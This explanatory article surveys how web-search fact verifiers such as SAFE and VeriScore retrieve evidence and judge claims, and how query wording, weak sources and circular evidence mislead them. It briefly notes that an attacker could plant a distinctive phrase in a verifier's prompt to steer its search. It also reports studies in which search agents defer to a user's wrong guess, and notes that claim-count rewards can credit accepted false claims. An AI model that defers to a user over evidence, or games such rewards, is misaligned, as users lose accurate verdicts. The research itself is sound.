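# How web search can mislead automated fact verification: claim wording, weak sources and circular evidence

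## How does a fact verifier that searches the web reach its verdict?

Automated fact verification uses a computer system to decide whether a statement is true, based on evidence the system finds itself. Early work focused on misinformation from people. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) traces the formal task to 2014 and the standard design to FEVER, a 2018 competition built on Wikipedia. In that design, a retriever selects passages from a collection of documents, then a second model compares the claim with those passages and predicts whether they support it, refute it or do not provide enough evidence to decide.

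Fact verifiers now also check text written by language models. A chatbot's answer can contain dozens of statements, most of them right and a few invented, so a single verdict on the whole answer is of little use to a reader. Newer systems therefore first split the text into atomic claims, which each contain one checkable piece of information, and then check each claim separately. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) call this the decompose-retrieve-verify pipeline in *ElementCheck* and describe it as the usual way to evaluate long answers.

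Systems differ in their evidence store, the collection the verifier may search. FActScore, a metric from 2023, used Wikipedia. In one example from *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), FActScore rejected a true statement about who directed a film because it looked only at the Wikipedia page of the actor whose biography it was checking. Many later systems search the open web instead. A search-augmented verifier is a system that searches for evidence on a claim and has a language model judge the claim against that evidence.

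### One claim, from text to verdict

In an invented example, a chatbot writes a short biography of a chemist, Lena Orvik, which includes the sentence "She won the Halden Prize for chemistry in 1987 and later moved to Bergen." In this scenario, Orvik and the prize are real, but she never won it.

The verifier first prompts a language model to extract the atomic claims. The model should return "Lena Orvik won the Halden Prize for chemistry in 1987" and "Lena Orvik later moved to Bergen", replacing the pronoun "she" with the name so that each claim can be searched for. For *VeriFact* (2025), four annotators checked 451 facts that one well-known verifier had extracted at this step and found 12.68% of them incomplete, often because the rewriting had dropped necessary context. Dropping a qualifier can change whether a claim is true, for example if "colleagues expected Orvik to win" becomes "Orvik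 won".

Next the system writes one or more search queries, such as "Lena Orvik Halden Prize chemistry 1987". The query can introduce false support, because a search that repeats the claim's words favours pages that also use them. A list of Halden laureates would be counter-evidence, a source that contradicts the claim, but the search may not return the list because Orvik's name isn't on it.

The search engine returns a ranked list of pages, each with a title, a link and a snippet, which is a short extract of the page shown under the title. Many verifiers read only the snippets. Others open the pages and select passages from them. One variant of ElementCheck downloads the full text of the top five pages, cuts it into chunks and keeps the five chunks that best match the sentence. The best match for Orvik might be an unsigned profile on a website that anyone can edit, which calls her "winner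 of the 1987 Halden Prize for chemistry". A source like this can also lead to false support, because its wording fits the claim perfectly but doesn't show where the writer got the information.

A language model then receives the claim and the passages in one prompt and returns a verdict, often with a few lines of reasoning. If the prompt includes that profile and nothing that contradicts it, the verdict is likely to be "supported". The profile's origin can also introduce error. A language model may have written it, and may have copied the chatbot's mistake or made the same one independently. The page would then add no independent evidence, but its snippet would look the same as one from an independent source.

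False support is a verdict of "supported" on a false claim, as in this example. False rejection is the opposite error, a verdict of "refuted" or "unsupported" on a true claim. Once every claim has a verdict, the system counts the verdicts and reports a score.

### SAFE and VeriScore

Two methods from 2024 set the pattern for much of what followed. One is SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. According to *PASS-FC* (2025), SAFE splits a response into self-contained facts, decides whether each is relevant to the user's prompt, and checks the relevant ones through repeated Google searches. It labels each fact "supported", "not supported" or "irrelevant". By default it writes and runs five queries per fact, one after another, however easy the claim is, and judges the fact only after the last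 search. Zhao and colleagues found that it took about 28 minutes and cost about 49 cents per response when nothing ran in parallel.

One cheaper design, *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024), lets the model stop searching as soon as it is confident, which cut search costs by a factor of 16.5 on average with about the same accuracy. But a model that is confident from the start may not search at all, so its verdict is based only on what it learned in training.

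The Decoder reported the original comparison of SAFE's ratings of 16,011 facts with human ratings from the earlier FActScore dataset. The two agreed on 72%. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76 cases and the humans in 19. If every shared rating was correct, SAFE would have been right about 93% of the time. The news site presented this as a machine beating human annotators, but Zhao and colleagues point out that the annotators had to work from preset Wikipedia pages, while SAFE could search Google. Some of the human "errors" were presumably due to information missing from those pages. Zhao and colleagues ran their own test on 786 facts from biographies, with three annotators per fact who could use the whole internet. SAFE matched the majority on 84.5% of these facts.

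Zhao and colleagues' own system, which tries Wikipedia first and then runs a single Google query for each remaining fact, reached 89.3%. SAFE's four extra searches per fact therefore produced no visible improvement. Many of its queries returned the same results, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that the surplus text interfered with the judge's verdicts.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, objected that SAFE extracts everything, including opinions and personal anecdotes, and that its relevance check discards good claims. In a trial on 211 claims, the check removed 11%, and more than half of those were relevant. VeriScore is simpler. It goes through the response sentence by sentence, with neighbouring sentences as context, and extracts only claims that evidence could settle. It searches Google once per claim, using the claim's exact wording as the query, and gives the judge the title,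 snippet and link of up to ten results. Annotators found that the top result supported or contradicted the claim only 35.6% of the time, and the tenth only 13.3%.

To test the judging step, Song and colleagues had three people label 320 claims. All three labelled 50 of these claims and agreed completely on 82% of them. A small open model that the team trained as a judge reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and mistaken verdicts) of 0.84 against the human labels. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, later audited 300 VeriScore verdicts and found 84% agreement with two annotators. Where the annotators agreed with each other, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

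These figures suggest that false support is uncommon, but they measure something narrower than Zhao's test did. Song's annotators judged each claim *given the search results*, and Amatya's count treats a claim as unsupported if the evidence leaves it open. If the snippets are wrong, the annotator and the model will both be wrong, and the audit will count this as agreement. A careful annotator given the same ten snippets for the Orvik claim would also mark it "supported". The 97% is therefore good evidence that the judge reads its passages properly, but weak evidence that the claims it accepts are true.

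### How the search finds its passages

Word-matching retrieval scores a document by the words it shares with the query. BM25, the standard formula, adds up a contribution from each query word. Rare words count for more, so "Orvik" outweighs "chemistry". Each repetition of a word adds less to the score, so the tenth "Orvik" on a page adds much less than the second. BM25 also lowers the scores of long documents, because their length alone makes matches more likely. The list of Halden laureates shares "Halden", "Prize" and "1987" with the query, but it is at a disadvantage to the short profile because it lacks the query's rarest word and is probably long.

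Embedding retrieval tries to match texts by meaning. A neural network turns the query and every passage into vectors, which are lists of several hundred numbers. The network is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The system returns the passages whose vectors point most nearly in the same direction as the query's. A passage such as "the 1987 award went to Orvik for her work on catalysts" can therefore rank high even if it shares few words with the query. The method can do badly on text unlike its training data.

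Neither approach is always better. Usmanova and colleagues tested both kinds on four collections. On biomedical claims, a system that searches by vectors placed 73% of the relevant abstracts in its first five results, against 22% for TF-IDF, an older relative of BM25. On claims from the open web, TF-IDF did better, at 13%, while both neural systems were below 8%. Commercial engines use their own ranking rules, which *FactSearch* (Fang and Mackenzie, 2026) describes as opaque and liable to change with time and place. BM25 and embeddings both measure how similar two texts are, and a page that is wrong about Orvik can match the claim as closely as a page that is right.

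Accuracy depends heavily on which passages the search retrieves. When Usmanova and colleagues replaced the retrieved passages with ones that human annotators had selected, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points across models. Changing the model that judges the claim seems to matter less. When Fang and Mackenzie kept their search set-up but moved from GPT-4 to the much newer GPT-5.2, accuracy on single claims rose from 91.1% to 92.7%. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Fang and Mackenzie used an easier benchmark with less room to improve, but a better model does not improve the evidence it is given.

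### "Refuted" and "not enough evidence"

A claim may lack support because a source contradicts it or because no source settles it. Song and colleagues define three verdicts by the parts of a claim, which for Orvik are the person, the prize, the field and the year. The claim is supported if the search results support every part and contradict none. It is contradicted if the results contradict at least one part and nothing supports that part. It is inconclusive if at least one part has neither support nor contradiction in the results, or has both.

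Of Song and colleagues' 320 labelled claims, 176 were supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Because so few were contradicted, they merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into "unsupported", and VeriScore has reported two labels since. SAFE's "not supported" label also covers both cases. FactSearch classifies claims only as factual or not, and tends to classify a claim as not factual when its sources conflict.

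Merging refuted and unsettled claims into one label is convenient but loses a lot of information. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) had gpt-5-mini write encyclopedia articles from memory and checked the claims against Wikipedia with three labels. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and could not settle 30.5%. A two-label scheme would report the last two figures as "about 32% unsupported", which a reader could easily take to mean that the model gets a third of its facts wrong. Leaving out the unsettled claims would make the same articles about 98% correct, but that isn't the model's true accuracy either.

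The evidence suggests that the claims a verifier leaves unsettled are a mixture of true and false. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) labels such claims "undecidable". Two annotators looked into 570 of them and found 57% factual and 43% not. Further searching does not always help. Song and colleagues looked for more evidence on 15 inconclusive claims. They confirmed one from the full text of a page that the search had already found, and two were too vague to check. For the other twelve, a wider search found weak counter-evidence on one and nothing on the rest.

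The distinction between "refuted" and "not enough evidence" matters to anyone who has to act on the verdict. "Refuted" on the Orvik claim means that a source names another winner, so an editor can correct the sentence. "Not enough evidence" means that the editor needs to search again or consult an archive that is not online. If the system reports only "unsupported", the editor can't tell which of these applies. Using that single label also makes false rejections look correct, because a true claim about an obscure chemist with no evidence on the web gets the same verdict as a fabrication.

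### From verdicts to a score

The usual summary of a verifier's verdicts is precision, the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. If Orvik's biography contains ten claims and only the one about a prize is false, a verifier that accepts all ten reports a precision of 10/10. A better verifier, which rejects the prize claim, reports a lower precision of 9/10.

False rejections pull the other way, and the two errors can hide each other. Let *t* be the share of claims that are true, *r* the rate at which the verifier rejects true claims and *a* the rate at which it accepts false ones. Then

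S/T = *t*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *t*)*a*.

Xie and colleagues report that FIRE, running on GPT-4o-mini, rejected 16% of the true claims and accepted 26% of the false ones on a benchmark with 472 true and 159 false claims. A text with that mix is 75% true and would score about 69%, which is close to the true share even though FIRE accepted about a quarter of the false claims. FIRE's "true" verdicts were also right 91% of the time, because true claims outnumbered false ones three to one. For the same reason, VeriScore's 97% on accepted claims can't be used to work out what fraction of false claims it accepts.

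Precision favors short responses, because a response whose only claim is supported scores 100%. VeriScore therefore combines precision with a recall term, the smaller of 1 and S/K, where S is the number of supported claims and K is the median number of claims that models produce on that kind of prompt. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) drops K as a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reports S alongside precision instead.

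Researchers built these scores to compare models, and Song and colleagues used theirs to rank sixteen. *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024) instead runs VeriScore while the model is still producing its answer, so that the checks can improve the text. Several of the training methods that Amatya and colleagues compare base the reward on the number of supported claims, so a false claim that the verifier accepts raises it as much as a true one does.

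## How does the wording of a claim steer the search?

A verifier has to turn each claim into a search query, and the easiest way is to search for the claim itself, as VeriScore does. Other systems have a language model write the queries, but their prompts often steer it towards the claim's wording. The fact-checker in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) prompts its model for several queries per claim, from different angles, but also instructs it to use specific keywords and names from the claim, a rule taken from search engine optimisation. A query echo, which repeats the claim's own words, helps when the claim is true, but when the claim is false, the best-matching pages often make the same mistake.

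### Three ways to search for one prize

BM25 gives a word that appears on *n* of *N* pages a weight of roughly ln(*N*/*n*). Suppose the web in the Orvik example has a million pages, with "Orvik" on 40 of them (a weight of 10.1), "Halden" on 2,000 (6.2), "Lena" on 5,000 (5.3), "chemistry" on 20,000 (3.9), "prize" on 30,000 (3.5) and "1987" on 50,000 (3.0). The scores in the table add up these weights and leave out page length, repetition and very common words such as "won".

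Three pages are candidates for the search results. The unsigned profile contains all six words. An obituary describes Orvik's career in chemistry and lists the prizes she did win, but doesn't mention Halden or 1987. The list of Halden laureates contains the four words that aren't part of her name, alongside the name of the real winner.

| Query | Profile (repeats the error) | Obituary (doesn't mention Halden) | List of laureates (counter-evidence) |
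|---|---|---|---|
| "Lena Orvik won the Halden Prize for chemistry in 1987" | 32.0 | 22.8 | 16.6 |
| "What prizes did Lena Orvik win?" | 18.9 | 18.9 | 3.5 |
| "Who won the Halden Prize for chemistry in 1987?" | 16.6 | 7.4 | 16.6 |

When the claim is the query, the profile scores almost twice as high as the list. The other pages about Orvik are a bigger problem, because any page with her full name and the word "prize" also scores higher than the list, even if it doesn't mention Halden. Forty pages contain her surname, so they could fill all ten of VeriScore's results. The judge would then never receive the list, which is the only page that refutes the claim.

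The neutral question leaves out Halden and the year, so the profile loses its ranking advantage over the obituary. A judge that reads both finds the prize mentioned in the profile but missing from the obituary's list of her prizes. The omission is weak evidence against the claim, because obituaries leave things out, but it might be enough for a verdict of "not enough evidence".

The third query drops Orvik's name, so the list matches it as well as the profile does. The judge still gets the profile, which contains every word of the query, but now also gets the list, which names another winner. The query works because it leaves out the false part of the claim, but the verifier can't know in advance which part is false. If Orvik had won the prize, but in 1978, the verifier would need to drop the year instead.

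Widely repeated falsehoods are easier to check because fact-checkers usually quote a claim before refuting it, so a search that repeats the claim's wording can also find the refutation. But Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* that most false stories never get a fact-check. A chatbot's invented detail about an obscure chemist is even less likely to get one.

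### Retrieval by meaning

Embedding retrieval doesn't need shared words, but similarity of meaning is also a poor guide to whether a text contradicts a claim. *SparseCL* (2024) gives this as the reason ordinary similarity search struggles to find texts that refute a claim. In biomedical question answering, *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) describes embedding retrievers that treat passages on the same subject as if they confirmed the claim. Contradicting evidence is also rarer than supporting evidence and is worded differently.

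The system in *Negation is Not Semantic* therefore runs a separate search for contradictions. It collects 1,000 candidates instead of the usual 100 and keeps sentences that match one of 23 common patterns of clinical negation, such as "no evidence of". This method suits medicine, where researchers write down negative findings. It wouldn't help with Orvik, because the list of laureates contains no negation and contradicts the claim only by naming someone else. *Contrastive Learning to Improve Retrieval for Real-world Fact Checking* (2024) describes a similar difficulty with political and other real-world claims, where useful documents often word the answer differently from the question.

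Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, measured how far surface features can outweigh content. They built pairs of documents that differed in one respect and compared how embedding retrievers scored them, with 250 queries per test. The retrievers favoured documents that were short, had the key sentence at the start, repeated the name in the query or spelled it the same way.

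They then combined these features in a document without the answer and paired it with one that had the answer in the middle of unrelated text. For a question about who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the first document just repeated the title several times and mentioned mixed reviews. Even the best retrievers chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. A language model given the documents that the retrievers preferred did 34% worse than with no documents at all. Fayyaz and colleagues designed these pairs to be as hard as possible, so the 10% isn't an estimate for ordinary searches. But a short profile that opens with Orvik's name has most of the same advantages over a long list of laureates.

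Matching the claim's wording may help a page again when the judge reads it. *MillStone* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which Wan and colleagues compared pieces of evidence in pairs and found that relevance to the topic was the most persuasive factor for a model.

### Names, dates and distinctive phrases

Specific details make a query more precise, but a wrong detail can mislead the search. A wrong year, for example, favours pages with the same wrong year. The spelling of a name also affects ranking. In one of Fayyaz and colleagues' pairs, the query asked when "Seyhun" was born, and a text about the architect "Houshang Seyhoun" scored lower than the same text with the query's spelling. An archive that lists Orvik under a maiden name or a different transliteration could rank lower for the same reason.

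Even without the doubtful name in the query, an embedding retriever still favours answers that its training made more likely. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested eight retrievers on passages that differed only in the answer they named. The more probable an answer was under a retriever's underlying model, the higher the retriever ranked the passage, even when the passage stated the wrong relation. For "Who won the Halden Prize for chemistry in 1987?", such a retriever might rank a passage about a famous chemist who presented the prize above one about the little-known chemist who won it. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) raises the same concern about search systems built on language models, which may favour the familiar version of a claim over what the collection contains.

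The best field data on query echo comes from human searches. In one experiment, Aslett and colleagues asked participants to use Google to check news articles less than three days old, and a browser plug-in recorded their queries and the top ten results. About 9% of the 930 queries on false or misleading articles were the article's exact headline or web address. Of these, 77% returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% of the other queries. Some of that gap arises because a search for a headline will find the article itself. Excluding the original article from the results, the figures were 57% and 18%.

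One of the headlines was about an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included that phrase, 63% returned at least one unreliable site, while searches that included "famine" without the full phrase returned none. Reliable outlets write about famine but have little reason to call it "engineered famine". Unreliable publishers sometimes repeat a distinctive phrase so that readers will search for it, and an attacker who can get such a phrase into a verifier's prompt could likewise lead the verifier to search for it.

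The participants chose their own queries, so the comparison isn't controlled. They may have copied headlines more often for stories that had little reliable coverage anyway. The effect on a verifier could be larger, because VeriScore copies the claim into its query every time rather than 9% of the time. It could also be smaller, because VeriScore's claims are a language model's paraphrases, so a publisher's phrase gets into the query only if the chatbot used it.

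### Questions that assume the answer

A question can also take the claim for granted. "Why did Lena Orvik win the 1987 Halden Prize?" contains nearly all the words of the claim and adds a request for a reason. Pages that credit her with the prize "for her work on catalysts" fit this query well. The list of laureates gives no reasons, so it fits even worse than before.

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) grades queries by how strongly they presuppose a claim. The weakest express neutral interest in the topic. Slightly stronger queries express mild acceptance ("It seems reasonable to me that..."), and the next level mentions evidence from an unnamed source. In stronger queries still, the user attributes the claim to a credible source and asks for an article that validates it. In the strongest, the user demands a text that establishes the claim as undeniable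 fact.

A presupposition can affect a model's answer directly as well as through the search. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, found that rewording questions changed how often models were right when they answered without searching. One question asked whether science has proven that MSG, a flavour enhancer, is harmful in small doses. The variants asked which evidence supports or challenges that view, or began with "Why has" or "Why hasn't".

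Retrieved documents don't necessarily correct the effect of a question's wording. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) compared neutral health questions with ones that presupposed a right or wrong answer. In every model and dataset, answers were correct most often when the question presupposed the right answer and least often when it presupposed the wrong one. A wrong presupposition often outweighed helpful documents in the prompt.

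Searching can make a false premise harder to spot. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) examined unanswerable questions, including some that rest on a false premise. Access to search made models more accurate on answerable questions but less likely to decline unanswerable ones. Models declined much more often when the results included evidence against the premise, but a query worded as if the premise were true is less likely to return such evidence.

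A verifier can avoid part of this problem by giving the judge the bare claim instead of the question it used for the search. The question's wording can then affect the verdict only through the evidence the search returns.

### Different evidence, similar verdicts

Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, tested how much that matters. They used HerO, a fact-checking system that has a language model write short passages from an imagined fact-check of the claim, then searches for real sentences that resemble those passages rather than the claim itself. The passages should contain words that are likely to appear in real evidence. But the model writes them before the system retrieves any evidence, so the model's bias for or against the claim can slant the search.

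To slant the search, Bakke and Heggelund had the small open model Llama 3.1 8B write passages supporting, refuting and giving both sides of each of 500 real-world claims. They then ran the rest of the system separately on each set of passages. BM25 selected candidate sentences from a fixed collection, and an embedding model reranked them. Llama then turned the top-ranked sentences into questions and answers, which it used to judge the claim.

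The slant of the search changed the evidence substantially. Bakke and Heggelund measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It was 0.42 between the supporting and refuting searches and 0.56 between the refuting and balanced ones. They describe this as about half of the documents being unique to each perspective, which slightly overstates the difference. If two sets are the same size and have a Jaccard index of *J*, they share a fraction 2*J*/(1 + *J*) of their documents, so about 41% of each set differed in the first comparison and 28% in the second.

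The verdicts changed much less. The unmodified system labelled 142 claims "supported" and 334 "refuted", and gave the other 24 one of two undecided labels. With supporting passages, the share of "supported" verdicts rose by 4 percentage points and the share of "refuted" verdicts fell by the same amount, a net change of 20 claims. With refuting or balanced passages, no label's share changed by more than 0.8 percentage points.

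The different searches probably led to similar verdicts because they found evidence with much the same content. Bakke and Heggelund traced one false claim, about a politician and a company accused of hospice fraud, through all the conditions. Three of the four searches had the same three items among their top results, and the refuting search had two of those three. The collection came with the claims and contained material from major news outlets and fact-checking sites, so every search had good counter-evidence to find. The judge did use its evidence. When Bakke and Heggelund had Llama judge the same claims from memory, it answered "not enough evidence" for 235 of them, compared with 12 in the full system, and "refuted" for only 133. When the necessary evidence is easy to find, most remaining errors happen after the search. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) found that 56 of 62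 errors occurred although the judge had all the reference evidence.

Refusals also weakened the test. Llama declined to write at least one supporting passage for 94 of the 500 claims, including one that 5G causes COVID-19, but almost never declined to write a refuting one. This probably made the supporting search less slanted on some of the false claims that matter most here. But the effect can't have been large, because only 5.3% of the supporting passages were refusals, and most of the 94 claims still had several that weren't.

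The totals may also stay the same while individual verdicts change, for example if ten claims move from "supported" to "refuted" and ten others move the opposite way. The hospice claim got three different verdicts: "conflicting evidence" from the supporting search, "refuted" (the correct verdict) from the refuting and balanced searches, and "not enough evidence" from the unmodified system. So the experiment is good evidence that a slanted search doesn't push verdicts far in one direction when the collection is good, but weaker evidence that the verdict on any given claim would stay the same.

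### A wrong guess at the start

HerO searches once and follows a fixed sequence of steps. Some newer verifiers are agents, models that write their own queries and choose which results to open and when to stop. A wrong assumption at the start can affect all these choices.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) uses small fictional worlds to find out where such agents go wrong. Each world has 19 to 29 documents, typically 17 or 18 words long, and a question such as who wrote a certain set of tables. Three documents name the right author and three name the wrong one. The right answer comes from firsthand records of the time and the wrong one from later records, so a careful reader has a reason to prefer the right one. The agent can make eight tool calls, either to search by keyword or to open a document. It can't answer from memory because the names are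 invented.

In one condition, the user asks only the question. In another, the user also names a wrong candidate, says they believe this is the answer but aren't sure, and asks the agent to check. Xiao and Yu ran ten models on 200 worlds but left Claude Fable 5 out of this comparison because too many of its responses were missing. The arrows in the table run from the plain question to the question with the wrong guess. The last column covers only the wrong-guess trials in which the agent opened counter-evidence, meaning a document that names the right author.

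| Model | Change in accuracy (points) | Search returned counter-evidence (%) | Agent opened it (%) | Followed the wrong guess after opening it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | 76.0 → 20.5 | 75.5 → 20.5 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | 75.5 → 34.5 | 75.5 → 33.0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | 75.5 → 66.0 | 58.0 → 25.5 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | 75.5 → 75.0 | 74.5 → 67.5 | 45 |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 75.5 → 75.3 | 75.5 → 73.7 | 25 |
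| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −15.2 | 75.3 → 75.4 | 75.3 → 74.4 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.0 | 75.5 → 75.5 | 73.5 → 75.0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +2.0 | 79.5 → 80.5 | 76.5 → 78.0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 | 77.0 → 79.0 | 76.5 → 77.0 | 0 |

The same wrong guess misled different models at different stages of the search. The two GPT models mostly failed to retrieve the counter-evidence, and the obvious reason is query echo. Luna put the suggested name in 79% of its queries, up from 14% without the guess, and Sol in 68%, up from 15%. Sol still opened counter-evidence in a third of its trials, and in those it never followed the guess. Qwen3-Next usually retrieved the counter-evidence but didn't open it. GLM-5 and Haiku opened it about as often as without the guess, and MiniMax slightly less often, but all three still frequently gave the wrong answer.

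More query echo doesn't always mean more errors. Opus 5 also used the suggested name more often, in 29% of its queries instead of 16%, but lost no accuracy. MiniMax used it less often, yet its accuracy fell by 21.5 points.

Xiao and Yu hesitate to call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, because a model that defers to the user would produce similar results. A user who says "I believe the answer is X" gives the agent a reason to favour X. A correct guess from the user generally improved accuracy, by as much as 30.5 points for Luna. When the agents had to state their own guess before searching, changes in accuracy ranged from −6.0 to +9.5 points, and only GLM-5's increase was statistically detectable. This might mean deference to the user matters more than having a hypothesis, but the agents' guesses also differed in content from the user's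 and were sometimes right.

The search tool causes a second ambiguity because it ranks documents by shared words. An agent that searches for the suggested name will get documents containing that name, even if it only meant to check the suggestion. Xiao and Yu can't separate a preference for confirming evidence from this effect of the ranking. The distinction matters less for a verifier, because the judge lacks the counter-evidence either way. Every claim a verifier receives is also a suggested answer. "Lena Orvik won the Halden Prize" names a candidate as the user's guess does, but without the user's personal endorsement.

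### Telling the agent to look for counter-evidence

Xiao and Yu tried two remedies on six of the models: instructing the agent to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis before answering, and having it open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen.

The first instruction worked better. Under the wrong guess, it raised accuracy by 40.0 points for Sol, 30.1 for GLM-5, 30.0 for Luna and 23.0 for Qwen3-Next. Sol recovered nearly all the accuracy it had lost. Sonnet 4.6 had lost none and stayed about the same, while MiniMax fell by 10.5 points. The second instruction, to read both sides, raised accuracy by 21.0 points for Sol, 16.5 for Luna, 11.2 for GLM-5 and only 1.5 for Qwen3-Next, and lowered it by 12.5 for MiniMax. A likely weakness of the second instruction is that it covers only the candidates an agent has already seen, and an agent whose queries all contain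 the wrong name may never see another one.

Opening more counter-evidence doesn't explain all of these gains. GLM-5 opened it only 1.5 points more often under the first instruction but improved by 30.1 points, so the instruction must have changed how the model used documents it was already opening. MiniMax opened counter-evidence 7 points more often and did worse. Xiao and Yu call these tests exploratory, but the results suggest that anyone who adds such an instruction should check its effect on their particular model by measuring the accuracy of the answers instead of counting opened pages.

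In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models tend to choose confirming tests, which fit their current guess. Their task had no search engine and no user opinion, so neither of the two ambiguities arises. They adapted Peter Wason's 1960 psychology experiment. The model is given three numbers that fit a hidden rule. In each of up to 45 rounds, it states a guess, proposes another three numbers and is told whether they fit the rule. If the model is given 2-4-6 and guesses "even numbers", 8-10-12 fits the guess and 3-5-7 doesn't. If the rule is "any increasing numbers", the answer to both tests is yes, but only the yes to 3-5-7 shows that the guess is wrong.

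In all eleven set-ups (some models appear twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning), models proposed more tests that fitted their guess than tests that didn't. The ratio of non-fitting to fitting tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and models tended to find the rule more often in set-ups with a higher ratio. Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. With the first, the model had to propose a test that was the opposite of the last one in some respect. With the second, it had to look for two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. In the six set-ups with reasoning, average success rose from 42% to 56%. Without reasoning, the results in their table average 19% with the plain prompt, 25% with the first of these prompts and 13% with the second.

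A test that fits the guess isn't always a sign of bias. Jhaveri and colleagues cite later work in psychology noting that such a test can also refute the guess if the true rule is narrower. Searching for the claim's own words is a test of this kind. It would work well if the web had pages about Orvik and the prize only when she had won it, because an empty result would then count against the claim. But while the feedback in the number game is always true, a search engine returns whatever matches, true or not, so a false claim can also pass the test.

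### When the verdict changes

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, separated the effect of a search's wording from the effect of its results in experiments with people. They randomly assigned participants to google one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, opinions afterwards differed in the direction of the assigned phrase. In a follow-up on caffeine, they told participants they would see results for its benefits, its risks or both, but showed everyone the same results, from the search for both. Opinions then didn't differ, which suggests that the phrases had changed opinions only through the pages they returned.

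A verifier that judges a fixed set of passages against a neutrally worded claim should behave similarly. The search terms affect the verdict when they determine whether the results include the decisive counter-evidence. In Bakke and Heggelund's collection, most searches could find something decisive, and the totals hardly changed. By contrast, only one page on the web refutes the Orvik claim, and a search for the claim's own words may well miss it. The stable verdicts are therefore reassuring about well-covered claims but are weak evidence about obscure ones. Searching again may not help either. When Leung and Urminsky had people search a second time in their own words, their final beliefs were no less tied to their initial ones, but showing them broader results did make a difference.

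Agents that choose what to read are more exposed, because the order of the results can affect their answers even when nothing is missing. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu returned the same three documents on the first page of results but swapped the one with the wrong answer and the one with the right answer. Agents gave the wrong answer more often when it came first, by 7.6 to 66 points in the nine models with a reliable estimate. When the prompt contained all the relevant documents in full, their order had no detectable effect in nine of the ten models. The two tasks differ in more than document order, since agents in the search task had only three tool calls and saw only short snippets until they opened a document. But many verifiers work under similar limits, and a query echo tends to put the page that repeats the claim at the top.

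## Why can a matching snippet from a poor source count as proof?

A matching page's value as evidence depends on whether the passage is about the claim, states it, and comes from an author who could know if it was true.

The unsigned profile of Orvik does very well on the first two, but its author may know nothing about the matter. The obituary's author may be better informed but doesn't state the claim. The prize committee, which certainly knows who won, names someone else. A verifier that looks only for a passage stating the claim will pick the profile.

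### Relevance, entailment and reliability

A passage is relevant if it is about the claim. It entails the claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is. It is reliable if its author was likely to get the matter right and report it honestly.

A passage that entails a claim proves it only if the passage is true. If a passage *E* entails a claim *C*, then P(*C*) ≥ P(*E*), so the claim is at least as likely to be true as the passage. If the profile has a 95% chance of being right, Orvik has at least a 95% chance of having won, but if the profile's chance is 10%, the entailment guarantees only 10%. A judge can be certain that the profile entails the claim without knowing how likely the profile is to be right.

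A judge can usually tell from the text alone whether a snippet is relevant and whether it entails the claim. Reliability depends on facts outside the text, such as what records the author had, whether anyone checked the work and whether the author gains if readers believe it. A source's reliability also varies from claim to claim. A local Bergen newspaper may be reliable about when Orvik moved there but not about a prize from 1987.

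VeriScore's definition of "supported" covers only relevance and entailment, not who published the results, even though the judge receives each page's link.

Song and colleagues examined 80 claims from GPT-4o's answers to explanatory questions and its continuations of recent non-fiction books. VeriScore had accepted half of them. The accepted claims resembled encyclopedia text, and the snippets supporting them matched their wording or meaning. One claim was that Indigenous women in Australia were not fully enfranchised until much later, and the matching snippet gave the year as 1962, six decades after other women.

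VeriScore rejected the 40 claims because the snippets didn't mention some part of the claim or didn't connect its parts, not because there was direct evidence against them. For example, no snippet mentioned both stuffed tigers and Japan before the Meiji era. Song and colleagues concluded that a verifier needs to do more than match text, because a failed match doesn't show whether the model made the claim up. They were mainly worried about rejected claims, but a successful match doesn't show this either.

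A snippet can also match a claim without entailing it. Another of their examples is the claim that winning a 1968 championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. Snippets could confirm both the win and the reputation without showing any connection between them.

### What a snippet leaves out

Sometimes a snippet makes a claim look true while the rest of the page shows that it is false. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Give Me More Details*, describe a claim from Arabic social media about mRNA vaccines. Someone who read only the search snippets would call it true, but the full text of the first result reports that no one had died in the vaccine trials, which makes the claim false.

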